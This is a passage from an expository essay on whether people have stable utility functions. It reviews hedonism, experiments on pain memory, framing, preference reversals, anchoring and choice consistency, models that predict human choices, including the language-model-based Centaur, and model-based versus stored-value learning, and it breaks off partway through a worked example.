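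A hedonist who explains a choice by an overwhelming feeling at the moment of choosing needs evidence of that feeling besides the choice itself. If the only sign that a woman felt a lifetime's satisfaction in a second is that she chose to die, the feeling explains her choice no better than a utility function fitted afterwards.

### Butler's objection

Joseph Butler, an English clergyman and philosopher, objected to hedonism in sermons published in the 1720s. Kusser and Spohn (1992), in *The Utility of Pleasure is a Pain for Decision Theory*, cite his view that happiness consists in an appetite or affection enjoying its object. A football fan enjoys his team's touchdown because he wanted the team to win, while the same touchdown depresses a fan of the other side. If the fan wanted only his own happiness, he would have hardly anything to be happy about. Butler made an exception for avoiding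 pain.

People also enjoy warmth and sweet food without first wanting anything else. And a hedonist could say that the fan started watching football because it was fun and only later came to care who won. So Butler's objection doesn't rule out that someone could be moved by pleasure alone.

It does apply to the man with the piano. A neighbour who made no promise and doesn't care about this one could let the same piano go out of tune and feel nothing. The man would feel guilty only because he cares about the promise. His forecast of guilt may explain why he pays the tuner this year, but it can't fully explain why the promise matters to him.

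### A circle in the calculation

Kusser and Spohn turned Butler's objection into an argument about expected utility. Their argument applies to anyone who tries to derive the utility of events in the world from the utility of feelings, even if they think other things matter too.

They begin with how a planner normally works out what an action is worth. Let A be something she could do and B a result she cares about. Write I(A) for how much she wants A for its own sake, E(A) for how much she wants it because of its results, and T(A) for the total. Then

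(1) E(A) = T(B) × P(B given A) + T(not B) × P(not B given A)

(2) T(A) = I(A) + E(A)

She starts with the value of B and the probabilities, and works out the value of A. This works as long as the probability of B doesn't depend on the value of A. When a woman flicks a light switch, the chance that the bulb comes on is the same however much she wanted to flick it. Her desires affect the outside world only through what she does, so once we know that she flicked the switch, we can ignore them.

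Feelings are different, because a desire can affect a later feeling without leading to any action first. Kusser and Spohn give the example of a woman who was miserable when she became pregnant two years ago, because she didn't want a baby, but is very happy to be pregnant now that she wants one.

Suppose a woman is deciding whether to join a choir. She doesn't want to join for its own sake, so I(A) = 0. Enjoying the choir is worth 10 units to her and not enjoying it is worth 0. If her chance of enjoying it were 0.6 however much she wanted to join, joining would be worth 6 units. But suppose her chance is 0.8 if joining is worth at least 5 units to her, and 0.2 if it is worth less. To calculate the value of joining, she then needs to know her chance of enjoying the choir, which depends on that same value.

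Kusser and Spohn conclude that the value of A, which we can call x, has to satisfy

(3) x = I(A) + T(B) × P(B given A and T(A) = x) + T(not B) × P(not B given A and T(A) = x)

In the choir example, two values for joining are consistent with her beliefs and the scores she gives to her feelings. If joining is worth 2 to her, she has a 0.2 chance of enjoying it, so its expected score is 10 × 0.2 = 2. If it is worth 8, she has a 0.8 chance, so its expected score is 10 × 0.8 = 8. If an evening at home is worth 5, she should stay at home in the first case and go to the choir in the second. Her beliefs and scores are the same in both cases, so they don't determine what she should do.

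For some people, there may be no value for an option that matches what they should expect from it. Imagine a man who tends to enjoy things only if he doesn't want them much. Suppose joining a choir is worth 10 to him if he enjoys it and 0 if he doesn't. His chance of enjoying it is 0.2 if he values joining at 5 or more, and 0.8 if he values it at less. If he values joining at 8, he should expect only 2 from it, but if he values it at 2, he should expect 8.

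She might try to escape the circle by assigning a probability to each value that joining might have for her and taking the average. But she could then calculate from that average what joining is worth to her, so she would no longer be uncertain and her original probabilities would be wrong. She could instead choose the highest value that satisfies the equation, since it promises the most enjoyment. Kusser and Spohn doubt that people can do this. Most of us have no idea how satisfying free climbing would be if we really wanted to climb, and we can't make ourselves want something just because wanting it would benefit us.

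People often get what they wanted and find that it doesn't satisfy them. This is a problem for another escape, which is to define satisfaction as getting what one wants. Kusser and Spohn instead treat equation (3) as a condition that a person's desires should meet. When someone loses the thrill she used to get from rock 'n' roll, her desire for it no longer matches the satisfaction she expects, and something has to change, though the equation doesn't determine what she should want instead.

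This problem doesn't arise every time feelings matter. Kusser and Spohn accept that a desire sometimes has a negligible effect on a feeling, as when someone tries an unfamiliar dish and finds she doesn't like the taste. Planning for a hot bath or a visit to the dentist probably works in the ordinary way. There is also no circle if the desire that affects the feeling is already fixed. The man with the piano can forecast his guilt if he cares about the promise for its own sake, but then his utility function includes the promise as well as the guilt. The argument is therefore much stronger against the view that only feelings count than against the view that they count among other things.

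### Choosing the longer pain

Psychological hedonists usually hold that people aim at what will feel best. Psychologists can test the stronger claim that people actually choose what will feel best if they measure feelings separately from choices. In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) call the weight of an outcome in a person's choices its decision utility, and how good or bad it feels at the time its experienced utility. They imagine a patient with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock and is indifferent between the toasters, so they have the same decision utility for him despite their very different experienced utilities.

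People with normal memories can make a similar mistake. In an experiment that Kahneman and others published in 1993, participants did two trials, one with each hand. In the short trial, they kept a hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In the long trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for another 30 seconds while the experimenter secretly warmed the water to 15°C. Half the participants did the short trial first. The participants later chose which trial to repeat.

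The long trial included all the pain of the short one plus another half-minute, yet 22 of the 32 participants chose to repeat it. Of the 21 who had reported a clear drop in pain during the extra half-minute, 17 chose the long trial, compared with only 5 of the other 11. When the experimenters ran the test again with 37 new people, 65 per cent chose the long trial.

Kahneman and colleagues explain this by how people remember pain. In their studies, people judged an episode by roughly the average of the pain at its worst and at its end, and almost ignored how long it lasted. The participants who felt the pain ease rated it at 8.5 on average after 60 seconds and at 4.4 after 90, on a scale that ran to 14. If the pain was at its worst after 60 seconds, averaging the worst and final ratings gives 8.5 for the short trial and about 6.5 for the long one, so the long one seems less bad.

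A hedonist can reply that the participants were trying to minimise pain and misjudged how to do it. This is plausible, because people who compare descriptions of a long and a short trial almost always choose the short one. The experiment refutes the claim that people choose what will feel best, but not the claim that they try to. It also gives little support to the claim that people choose by forecasting their feelings. The participants chose quickly, by asking themselves which memory they disliked less. This does not require forecasting how a third trial would feel.

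The same pattern appeared in a hospital. Researchers randomly assigned half of 682 colonoscopy patients to have the instrument left in place for about a minute after the examination ended. The extra minute was uncomfortable, but for many patients it hurt less than what came before, and patients who had it rated the whole procedure significantly better. The researchers hoped that patients with milder memories would be more willing to return for another examination if they needed one. If so, the extra discomfort could be good for them overall. For this sort of reason, Read (2024) argues in *Back to Kahneman* that we can judge an episode by its experienced utility only if it is fully independent of the other episodes in a person's life.

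People also misjudge their future feelings. *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation* (Kahneman and Sugden, 2005) describes two common errors. People underestimate how much they will get used to a change in their circumstances, and they exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about at the moment.

Errors like these can't explain a choice that goes against a person's own forecast. In 2012, the economist Daniel Benjamin and his colleagues looked for such choices by describing pairs of options in surveys and asking people which they would choose and which they thought would make them happier. The two answers usually agreed, but there were systematic exceptions. People's expectations about things like their sense of purpose and their family's happiness helped predict their choices, even after the researchers accounted for how happy people expected to be themselves.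 These choices were hypothetical, so they are weaker evidence than real ones, but they fit the view that people care a lot about their own happiness and also care about other things.

### The experience machine

In 1974 Robert Nozick proposed a thought experiment that separates feelings from everything else. He imagined a machine that could give a person any experiences she liked, such as writing a great poem or loving someone who loves her back. While inside, she would think it was all real. If people care only about how their lives feel, they should want to plug into it.

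Most people say they wouldn't plug into a machine that gave them years of bliss. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* cites one survey in which 84 per cent refused and another in which 71 per cent did. Some hedonists answer that people refuse because the thought of plugging in distresses them. That may be true, but someone who maximised her future pleasure would accept a few minutes of distress for years of bliss. If the distress stops her anyway, she is acting on a present feeling rather than planning for the best future ones.

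A bigger problem is that many people don't accept the terms of the thought experiment. In the survey where 84 per cent refused, about a third of those who refused gave reasons that conflicted with the story, such as worrying that the machine would break down. A person who refuses for that reason may still care only about her experiences.

People may also refuse Nozick's offer because they prefer whatever life they already have. To test this, Felipe De Brigard reversed the story. As The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, someone tells you that your whole life has been a computer program and asks whether you want him to unplug you. According to Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, one group of 24 students read that their real life was in a maximum-security prison, another that they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, and a third read nothing about their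 real life. Many students preferred to stay in the machine. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, takes this as support for the idea that people may refuse Nozick's offer because of a bias towards the status quo, not a love of reality.

This weakens Nozick's argument, but it gives little support to psychological hedonism. If someone turns down a richer and more pleasant life in Monaco because she is used to the one she has, she isn't maximising pleasure either.

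Weijers tried to remove the bias in another way, by asking 82 people what a stranger called Boris should do in a version of the story where neither life was the status quo. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* reports that 54.5 per cent said Boris should choose the machine, while 16 per cent of 79 people said they would plug into the machine in Nozick's original story. Weijers attributes 16 points of the gap to removing irrelevant details, 12 to choosing for a stranger and 12 to neutralising the status quo. On these figures, the status quo explains less than a third of the gap.

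In a later survey, Weijers asked 140 Americans whether they should permanently enter a machine that would give them vastly more enjoyable experiences than ordinary life, and 42 per cent said yes. He then told another 101 people that all their friends and family had already gone into machines of their own, and 68 per cent said yes. The machine would feel just as good in both versions, so a strict hedonist who believed the story would accept in both. The people who would accept only in the second version presumably care about being with their actual friends and family.

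But Weijers asked people what would be best for themselves, and told them to ignore the effects on others. Someone could answer that the machine would be best for her and still refuse to enter it because her children need her. So the 42 and 68 per cent who said yes aren't all psychological hedonists. The surveys are better evidence about what people think makes a life go well than about what motivates them.

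### When predicted pleasure predicts choices

Predicted feelings account for some choices. *Pleasure, Utility, and Choice* (Mellers, 2004) reports experiments in which people chose between gambles with wins and losses of up to $32 and rated how they felt, or would feel, about the results, on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to 50 (very happy). The ratings depended on more than the amount won or lost. People who lost $8 when they could have lost $32 on either gamble gave an average rating of 10, while those who won $8 when they could have won $32 on either gamble gave an average of only 3.

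Mellers's theory explains such ratings by comparison and surprise. Suppose a gamble can have result A or result B, and the person doesn't think about the other gamble. Apart from a conversion to the rating scale, the pleasure she predicts from A is

R(A) = u(A) + d(u(A) − u(B)) × (1 − P(A))

Here u(A) is the utility of A relative to winning or losing nothing, and the function d gives her elation or disappointment at getting A when she could have got B. The last factor gives this comparison more weight when A is surprising. If she also thinks about the gamble she rejected, the theory adds a similar term for regret. The theory predicts that she will choose the gamble with the higher expected pleasure, which is the sum of the predicted pleasure of each result multiplied by its probability.

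The test isn't circular, because Mellers estimated the feelings from people's ratings and then used them to predict choices. Across five studies, the correlation between the theory's predictions and the share of people who chose each gamble ranged from 0.66 to 0.86. The correlation was much weaker for individuals, with medians of 0.34 and 0.38 in two conditions with 74 people altogether. If people picked each gamble half the time and the theory predicted each half the time, a correlation of 0.34 would mean that the theory predicted about two choices in three correctly, compared with one in two by guessing.

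Even this may overstate the role of feelings. People generally expect bigger wins to feel better, so someone who thought only about the money would often choose the same gamble. Mellers also tested the theory outside the laboratory, with women waiting for pregnancy tests, students taking a course, and people on a weight-loss programme. Most expected, on average, to feel good about their choice. But this is a weak test, because the researchers questioned the participants after they had chosen and didn't know what other options the participants had considered.

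The people in these studies were fairly good at forecasting their feelings, except for the dieters, who expected to feel worse about gaining weight than they did. Mellers suggests that they may have exaggerated the pain to keep themselves on the diet. Her theory doesn't require people to be hedonists. She points out that pleasure can come from acts of virtue, and a person who takes pleasure in helping someone may feel that pleasure because she wants that person to be well.

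### Dread, regret and the beliefs of other people

In economists' models of belief-based utility, a person's utility depends on what she believes or expects, as well as on what happens to her. David Bell, and separately Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, proposed one such model, regret theory, in 1982. In regret theory, a result is worth less if the person learns that another choice would have turned out better. Other models include the pleasure of looking forward to something, or the dread of waiting for it.

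Pezzulo and Rigoli cite an experiment in which people preferred to get an electric shock immediately rather than later, and some chose a stronger shock now over a weaker one later. If only the shocks counted as outcomes, choosing the stronger one would be a mistake. Pezzulo and Rigoli model such a person as a planner who forecasts her own state of mind and counts the dread of waiting as a bad outcome. They use the same approach for someone who orders dessert at the start of dinner and should consider that she will be full by the time it arrives.

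A simple version makes it clear what the model predicts. Suppose a shock of strength s after a wait of t minutes costs a woman

s + 2t

A shock of 50 after ten minutes then counts as 70 for her, so she prefers a shock of 60 now. She should make the same choice if the wait for the weaker shock is six minutes, because it then counts as 62. But if the wait is four minutes, it counts as 58, and she should wait. She should also choose the weaker shock for a friend who won't know it is coming, if she wants to spare him pain, because he won't dread it. An observer who estimates from one choice how much each minute of dread adds, and keeps that estimate fixed, can test the model on all the others.

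Models of guilt and embarrassment need similar restrictions. An experiment published in 2006 by Jason Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes suggests one. In a dictator game, one person decides how to divide some money with another, who has no say. The experimenters also let the first person take slightly less than the full amount and leave, in which case the other person would get nothing and never learn that there had been a game. Some people took this option. It seems senseless if only money counts, because they could have stayed and either kept everything or given the difference to the other person.

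The usual explanation is that they didn't want the other person to expect a share and be disappointed. If so, they wouldn't pay to leave a game that the other person would never find out about. When the experimenters tested this, hardly anyone paid, so what the other person would know clearly mattered. The experiment doesn't show whether people were avoiding their own embarrassment (scoring their own minds, in de Blanc's terms) or sparing someone else a disappointment (scoring the world).

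## Choice data: does one stable function predict what people choose?

In experiments, researchers can control the options, prices and information to test whether one simple, stable utility function predicts new choices. Such a function predicts quite well when people make a few dozen similar choices in one sitting, but much less well when researchers change the wording of a question or how people have to answer it.

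### Dividing money

Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, asked 176 economics students to divide tokens between themselves and an anonymous fellow student. In one problem, a student had 40 tokens, each worth three points to her if she kept it and one point to the other person if she passed it on. In another, the values were reversed. Each student solved 8 or 11 such problems, and the experimenters then picked one at random and paid 10 cents a point.

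Only 18 students violated GARP, the consistency condition in Afriat's theorem, and a tiny change in their choices would have removed the contradiction for 14 of them. Three students scored below 0.95, a common threshold, on the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), where a fully consistent person scores 1. Among simulated students who divided the tokens at random, 78 per cent violated GARP over 8 problems and 95 per cent over 11.

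Three simple utility functions fit 76 of the students exactly. Forty students kept everything, which maximises their own payoff, s. Another 25 always gave both people the same payoff, which maximises the smaller of s and the other person's payoff, o. The other 11 gave the tokens to whoever would get more points from them, which maximises s + o. These functions contain no numbers that an observer could adjust to fit the data, so the exact fit is stronger evidence than passing GARP. After watching a student split the first few payoffs equally, we could have predicted the rest of that student's choices.

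Some students also broke the assumption that more is better. In one session, the experimenters fixed the division of points and let the student decide how much each point was worth, from 0 to 10 cents. If she held 10 points and the other person held 130, lowering the value cost her a little and the other person a lot. About 23 per cent of students made choices like this, which a function increasing in both payoffs can't explain. A function that includes envy or a dislike of inequality could still fit these choices.

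Economics students may be unusually good at such tasks. In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Choi, Kariv and colleagues tested 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, participants divided points between a blue and a red account, at an exchange rate that changed each round. The computer then picked one account with equal probability, and only the points in that account counted.

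The average CCEI score was 0.881, so the budgets had to shrink by about 12 per cent to remove a typical participant's contradictions. About 23 per cent of participants had no contradictions, and 45 per cent scored above 0.95. The 25,000 simulated participants, who chose at random, all contradicted themselves, and their average score was 0.659. More than half of the real participants scored above 0.925, compared with about 5 per cent of the simulated ones, so chance doesn't explain the real participants' consistency.

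A CCEI score gives limited information about what went wrong. One large contradiction can lower it more than many small ones. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) describes the CCEI as by far the most widely used index of its kind. The paper interprets a score below 1 as inefficient spending, but mentions that the person may instead be unable to tell similar baskets apart. Choi and colleagues also counted how many of each person's 25 choices were consistent with one another, and the average was about 22.

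People can also choose badly while being perfectly consistent. Someone who always puts all her points in the blue account scores 1. But both accounts are equally likely to pay, so she would do better to put them all in the red account whenever red points are cheaper. To detect this, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each person's choices, with the colours swapped, and recalculated the score, and the average fell to 0.733. A utility function that depends on the colour of an account would explain the original choices, but few people would accept it as their true one.

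Participants who scored one standard deviation higher on consistency had, on average, 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth, even after the researchers accounted for income, education and several other differences. The researchers think consistency reflects a general ability to make good decisions. That is plausible, but a trait they didn't measure might make people both wealthier and more consistent.

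People have been less consistent in experiments with ordinary goods. Andreoni and Miller cite a study by Aurelio Mattei with 8 goods and 20 budgets, in which 30 to 50 per cent of participants violated GARP. Almost all random choosers would have violated it, so the participants were more consistent than chance, but many of them didn't maximise one function exactly.

### Becker's random buyers

People usually buy less of something when its price goes up. In a 1962 paper, the economist Gary Becker showed that this would happen even if nobody maximised anything, so it doesn't show that people weigh costs against benefits.

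Suppose that each shopper has £100 and spends a random share of it on apples, with every share from nothing to all of it equally likely. The average share is then one half, so if an apple costs p pounds, the average purchase is

100 / (2p)

On average, the shoppers buy 50 apples at £1 each, 25 at £2 and 12.5 at £4. They buy fewer as the price rises because the same money pays for fewer apples. Peck (2004), in *Teaching the Law of Downward Sloping Demand and Irrational Behavior*, points out that a utility maximiser could buy exactly these amounts. She would do so, for example, if her utility were the square root of the product of two quantities, the number of apples and the amount of everything else.

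Peck also simulated individual shoppers. Of the 14 whose purchases he lists, 8 bought more of a good at a higher price at least once. But on average, the 14 bought 37 units at a price of 1, 23 at a price of 2 and 15 at a price of 4. Someone who saw only these averages could easily conclude that the shoppers were responding sensibly to prices.

Becker's other shoppers are inert, and buy whatever they bought last time if they still can. When apples become more expensive, those who were spending all their money have to cut back on something, but only because they can no longer afford the same basket.

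Peck thinks the averages justify using utility functions, because economists mostly want to predict markets. *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018), a blog essay, draws the opposite conclusion from the same result. It argues that if limited budgets alone explain why demand falls, it is strange to keep assuming that people maximise utility. We also can't learn from market demand what people judge to be good for them. Each is right about a different use of the theory, since a government can use a falling demand curve to predict that a tax will reduce smoking, but not to judge whether smokers would be better off.

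Becker's result also weakens the case for utility functions based on their prediction that price ceilings cause shortages, because the same shortages would occur if shoppers chose at random. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* surveys six experiments that used random buyers as the alternative to utility maximisation, and judges the "as if" defence weak. *Are Consumers Rational?* (Cherchye, De Rock and Lanier, 2025) proposes to shift the burden of proof by assuming that a consumer behaves randomly unless her purchases provide enough evidence that she approximately maximises utility.

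### The disease problem

In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine that a disease was about to kill 600 people. One group chose between programme A, which would save 200 people, and programme B, which had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The other group chose between programme C, under which 400 people would die, and programme D, which had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would.

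A and C are the same programme, and so are B and D. Yet 72 per cent of the first group chose A and only 22 per cent of the second group chose C. If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least about half of the participants would have changed their answer if they had read the other version. A utility function that scores only how many people live and die can't explain this, whatever values it assigns to those outcomes.

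Richard Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment in 36 samples with more than 6,000 participants, and reported in 2014 that they had found the effect again, but about half as large as in the original. Some of the effect may come from how people read the problem. David Mandel argued, also in 2014, that "200 people will be saved" can mean that at least 200 will be, in which case A is better than C. When he wrote "exactly 200", the effect disappeared. But Christina Chick, Valerie Reyna and Jonathan Corbin still found the effect in 2016 after they removed the ambiguity, so this ambiguity probably isn't the whole explanation.

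Some people have inferred from framing effects that humans may not want states of the world at all. They point out that our eyes adjust to the light around us, so a pair of jeans looks the same blue indoors and in bright sun, and we can't tell how much light reached the eye. If the brain also scores options only by comparison with a reference point, it is hard to see how it could value anything in absolute terms.

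This argument is weak because people can care about things their senses don't detect. A woman can read her bank statement, understand what it means, and care whether she has £2 or £2 million. Adjusting to the light even helps her pursue what she wants, since she usually cares about the jeans and not the sun. Framing is instead a problem because many people choose differently in the two versions of the disease problem, even though both give them everything they need to work out how many will die.

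### Choosing and pricing

If a person prefers one gamble to another, she should also put a higher price on it. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found in 1971 that people often do the opposite. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that this was a flaw in how psychologists ran experiments, and in 1979 they published their own tests with real money. One of their pairs was:

- The safe bet: a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4, otherwise lose $1.
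- The long shot: an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16, otherwise lose $1.50.

The two bets have almost the same average payoff, about $3.85. When participants chose the safe bet from such a pair, they still priced the long shot higher 70 per cent of the time. After choosing the long shot, they priced the safe bet higher only 13 per cent of the time. Paying people according to their answers didn't eliminate the reversals.

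Someone who chooses the safe bet but asks more money for the long shot may have circular preferences, or she may misprice the long shot. In 1990, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman separated these explanations by adding a fixed sum of cash. Suppose this person prices the long shot at $6 and the safe bet at $3.50, and then chooses between each bet and $4. If she takes the $4 over the long shot, her $6 price overstates what it is worth to her. Overpricing of long shots accounted for about two thirds of the reversals they studied, and circular preferences for about a tenth.

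The likely reason is that when people name a price, they start from the prize, since both are amounts of money, and don't adjust enough for the small chance of winning it. This explanation is consistent with transitive preferences between gambles, but it means that an observer who estimates a utility function from prices will often predict choices wrongly.

### Prices that start from an arbitrary number

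In an experiment published in 2003, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked 55 business students to write down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars. The students said whether they would pay that price for each of six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard, and then stated the most they would pay for each. Students with digits in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth.

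The students' prices still made sense relative to one another. Nearly all of them offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball, and more for the better of two wines. Ariely and his colleagues called this pattern "coherent arbitrariness". It matters for the consistency experiments because a person could start from an arbitrary value, make her later choices fit it, and pass GARP. Her choices would then fit a well-behaved utility function, but they might have fit a different one if she had seen a different number beforehand.

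Later experiments suggest that the effect on prices is usually smaller. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found only weak effects in 2012. In 2020, Konstantinos Ioannidis, Theo Offerman and Randolph Sloof reported that an obviously random price did not change how much a large sample of people valued a bottle of wine. A 2021 meta-analysis by Lunzheng Li, Maniadis and Constantine Sedikides found a moderate average effect. So arbitrary numbers can affect what people will pay, but the keyboard prices are probably an extreme case.

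*Humans don't generally have utility functions*, a LessWrong post, uses a similar example to argue that people have cycles in their preferences. A toaster seems worth more when a more expensive toaster stands next to it, yet most people would say that adding an option they won't buy is worth almost nothing to them. The post concludes that they value the toaster more than itself. A shopper might reasonably infer something about quality from the other prices in a shop, much as Luce and Raiffa's diner learned something from the frogs' legs. But the students couldn't reasonably infer anything from digits they knew to be arbitrary.

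### Circular choices

Tversky tried to produce circular preferences in an experiment he published in 1969. He used five gambles, which ran in equal steps from a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4. He showed the chances as shaded parts of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win, and people tended to choose the bigger prize. When they compared the first gamble with the last, the difference in the chances was obvious, and they tended to choose the better chance. Tversky selected eight people who seemed prone to this pattern and offered them each pair 20 times. For most of them, the choices they made most often formed a circle.

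Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober replied in 2011 that circular majorities don't show circular preferences. Suppose a man's ranking of three gambles varies from day to day, and he spends a third of his days with each of these:

- A above B above C
- B above C above A
- C above A above B

A person whose ranking changes from day to day may never have circular preferences on any one day, yet over many days choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. A committee of three people with consistent preferences can produce circular majority votes in the same way.

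Regenwetter and his colleagues proposed a stricter test of intransitivity. If a person always has some transitive ranking, although not always the same one, then for any three options

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

where P is the share of occasions on which he chooses the first option over the second. The man in the example gets 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, so he passes. If he chose each gamble over the next in the circle 80 per cent of the time, he would get 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 1.4 and fail. When they reanalysed Tversky's data and results from many other studies, they found that much of the supposed evidence for intransitivity was compatible with changing but transitive preferences.

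This defends transitivity well, but it gives up the single stable function. A commenter on *Humans don't generally have utility functions* suggested that people may have utility functions that change quickly for trivial reasons, and admitted that in the long run this would be hard to distinguish from having none. In an experiment that Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva published in 2017, participants knowingly answered the same question several times in a row, and a large majority gave different answers to some questions. It is hard to believe that their tastes changed between answers. They may have been close to indifferent, or may have liked mixing their answers.

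### Adding error, reference points and probability weights

One way to keep a stable utility function is to assume that people maximise it with random errors. Choi and colleagues use a model of this kind to simulate imperfect choosers. With only two options, it gives the probability of choosing A over B as

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ × (U(A) − U(B))))

where γ measures how sensitive the person is to differences in utility. If A is better by one unit, she chooses it half the time when γ is 0, 73 per cent of the time when γ is 1, and 95 per cent of the time when γ is 3. She makes few expensive mistakes and many cheap ones. This one extra number can account for a great deal of the inconsistency in the budget experiments. It can't account for the disease problem, because a person who scores only lives should choose the certain programme equally often in both versions, however many errors she makes.

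Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, which they published in 1979 and revised in 1992, changes the function itself. It scores gains and losses relative to a reference point instead of final results, gives losses more weight than equal gains, and replaces probabilities with decision weights. In the 1992 version, the value of a gain or loss x is

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

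The numbers are estimates from one group of participants. In the theory, people also give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. With these estimates, a one-third chance of a gain gets a weight of about 0.34, and a two-thirds chance of a loss gets about 0.56.

If we replace dollars with lives, the theory predicts both majorities in the disease problem with the same parameters. If people take 600 deaths as the reference point, saving 200 lives for certain is worth 200^0.88, or about 106, and the gamble is worth 0.34 × 600^0.88, or about 94, so they choose the certain programme. If they take no deaths as the reference point, the certain loss of 400 lives is worth about −438 and the gamble about −353, so they gamble.

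Kai Ruggeri and colleagues repeated the 1979 study with 4,098 people in 19 countries and reported in 2020 that 94 per cent of the items replicated, although the effects were often smaller.

But prospect theory has more ways to fit the data than expected utility theory. A simple expected utility model might have one number for how quickly extra money loses its value and another for error. The 1992 version of prospect theory has five numbers before we add error: two for the curves for gains and losses, one for the extra weight of losses, and two for the decision weights. The researcher also has to choose the reference point. In the disease problem, the wording makes this fairly clear, but a worker who gets a £1,000 bonus after expecting £2,000 could see it as a gain or a loss. If we choose the reference point after seeing how he reacts, the theory can explain either reaction.

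Even with all these numbers, the standard theory gives each gamble one value, so it doesn't explain why people choose one bet but put a higher price on the other. It also doesn't explain why social security numbers affect how much people will pay. It still assumes that people score options and pick the best, but the scores are for changes from a reference point that wording can move. That makes them a poor candidate for a person's true preferences about how many people should die.

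### Predicting thousands of choices

A model with more adjustable numbers always fits old data at least as well as a simpler version of itself, so researchers compare models on choices they did not use to fit them. In 2021, Joshua Peterson and colleagues collected people's choices in nearly 10,000 pairs of gambles to make such a comparison. They trained neural networks, which are programs that learn patterns from examples, and made some of them follow the form of an existing theory. One network could learn a utility function of any shape but had to multiply utilities by probabilities, as expected utility theory does. Another could also learn decision weights. Others could let a gamble's value depend on the gamble it was paired with.

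With little data, the simpler theories predicted best, because the flexible networks fitted chance patterns in the sample. With more data, the networks that let each gamble's value depend on the other did better. The researchers then built an interpretable model that predicted almost as well. It mixes two utility functions and two sets of decision weights, in proportions that depend on the pair of gambles.

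So one function wasn't enough even for a single, artificial kind of choice. But the researchers predicted the share of people who would choose each gamble, not each person's choice, so two functions could mean that each person switches between them or that some people use one and some use the other.

Psychological theory still helped predict choices. Ori Plonsky and colleagues combined machine learning with a theory in which people compare average payoffs and also imagine a few possible results, sometimes in biased ways. Their model won a prediction competition in 2018, and in 2025 they reported that it also beat neural networks trained on far more data. The theory assumes that people think about what might happen, but it doesn't use a separate utility function for money.

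The most ambitious attempt so far, Centaur, covers much more than gambles. Marcel Binz and colleagues, who described it in 2025, made it by training one of Meta's language models on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Given a description of the experiment and what the participant has done so far, Centaur predicts the next choice. It predicted new participants' choices better than specialised psychological models did in almost every experiment, and also did well when the researchers changed a task's story or structure.

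Critics doubt that this makes Centaur a model of the human mind. Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist, pointed out that it could recall up to 256 digits in a memory test, while people usually manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the descriptions of some tasks with an instruction to give one particular answer, and found that Centaur often still predicted the original participants' choices. This suggests that it partly relies on patterns in the sequence of answers, since a person's earlier choices can be a good guide to her next one even without any information about what she is trying to do.

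Centaur's success shows that people's choices have regularities that the simpler models miss. It doesn't show that people have no utility functions, because the same program could be trained to predict the choices of perfect utility maximisers very well without containing an explicit utility function.

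## Learning experiments: planning compared with stored values

Centaur can predict a person's choices without showing whether she forecasts their outcomes. Researchers can test whether she does by giving her news that would change any forecast she makes about an action, then seeing whether she acts on the news before trying that action again. Much of this research compares the behaviour of people and animals with that of two algorithms for learning from rewards.

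### Two ways to score an action

Drummond and Niv describe both algorithms in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*. A planner has a model of its surroundings, which includes the states it could be in, the chance that each action leads from one state to another, and the reward in each state. To choose, it adds up the rewards it expects from each possible sequence of actions and takes the first step of the best one. This can take a lot of computation. With three options at every step, there are 9 possible sequences of two steps and 59,049 of ten.

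A stored-value learner has no such model. It keeps one number for each action in each situation, and corrects that number whenever it takes the action:

V ← V + α(r − V)

Here V is the stored score, r is the reward just received, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The difference r − V is the prediction error, so the score goes up when a reward is better than expected and down when it is worse. To choose, the learner only has to compare a few stored scores.

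However, the learner can't use news as a planner can. If it hears that the road home is closed, its score for that road won't change until it walks down the road, because the score is a single total that doesn't record how much depended on the road being open.

When the reward comes several actions later, the learner counts the stored value of the next state as part of the reward. Suppose a rat opens a door and then runs down a corridor to food worth 10 units. All its scores start at 0, and α is 0.5. The first trip raises the score for running down the corridor to 5 but leaves the score for opening the door at 0. On the second trip, the door leads to a place that is already worth 5, so the score for opening the door rises to 2.5. Value spreads back one action per trip, so long sequences need a lot of practice.

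### The poisoned cheese

An animal presses a lever and gets cheese worth 10 units. If it is a stored-value learner with α = 0.5 and a starting score of 0, three presses give

0 + 0.5 × (10 − 0) = 5

5 + 0.5 × (10 − 5) = 7.5

7.5 + 0.5 × (10 − 7.5) = 8.75

Now suppose it learns in another cage, where there is no lever, that the cheese is poisoned. The cheese is now worth −10. When a planner returns to the lever, it forecasts that pressing will produce cheese, values the cheese at −10, and leaves the lever alone. The stored-value learner's score for pressing is still 8.75, so it presses. Its score changes only after it eats the cheese that this press delivers:

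8.75 + 0.5 × (−10 − 8.75) = −0.625

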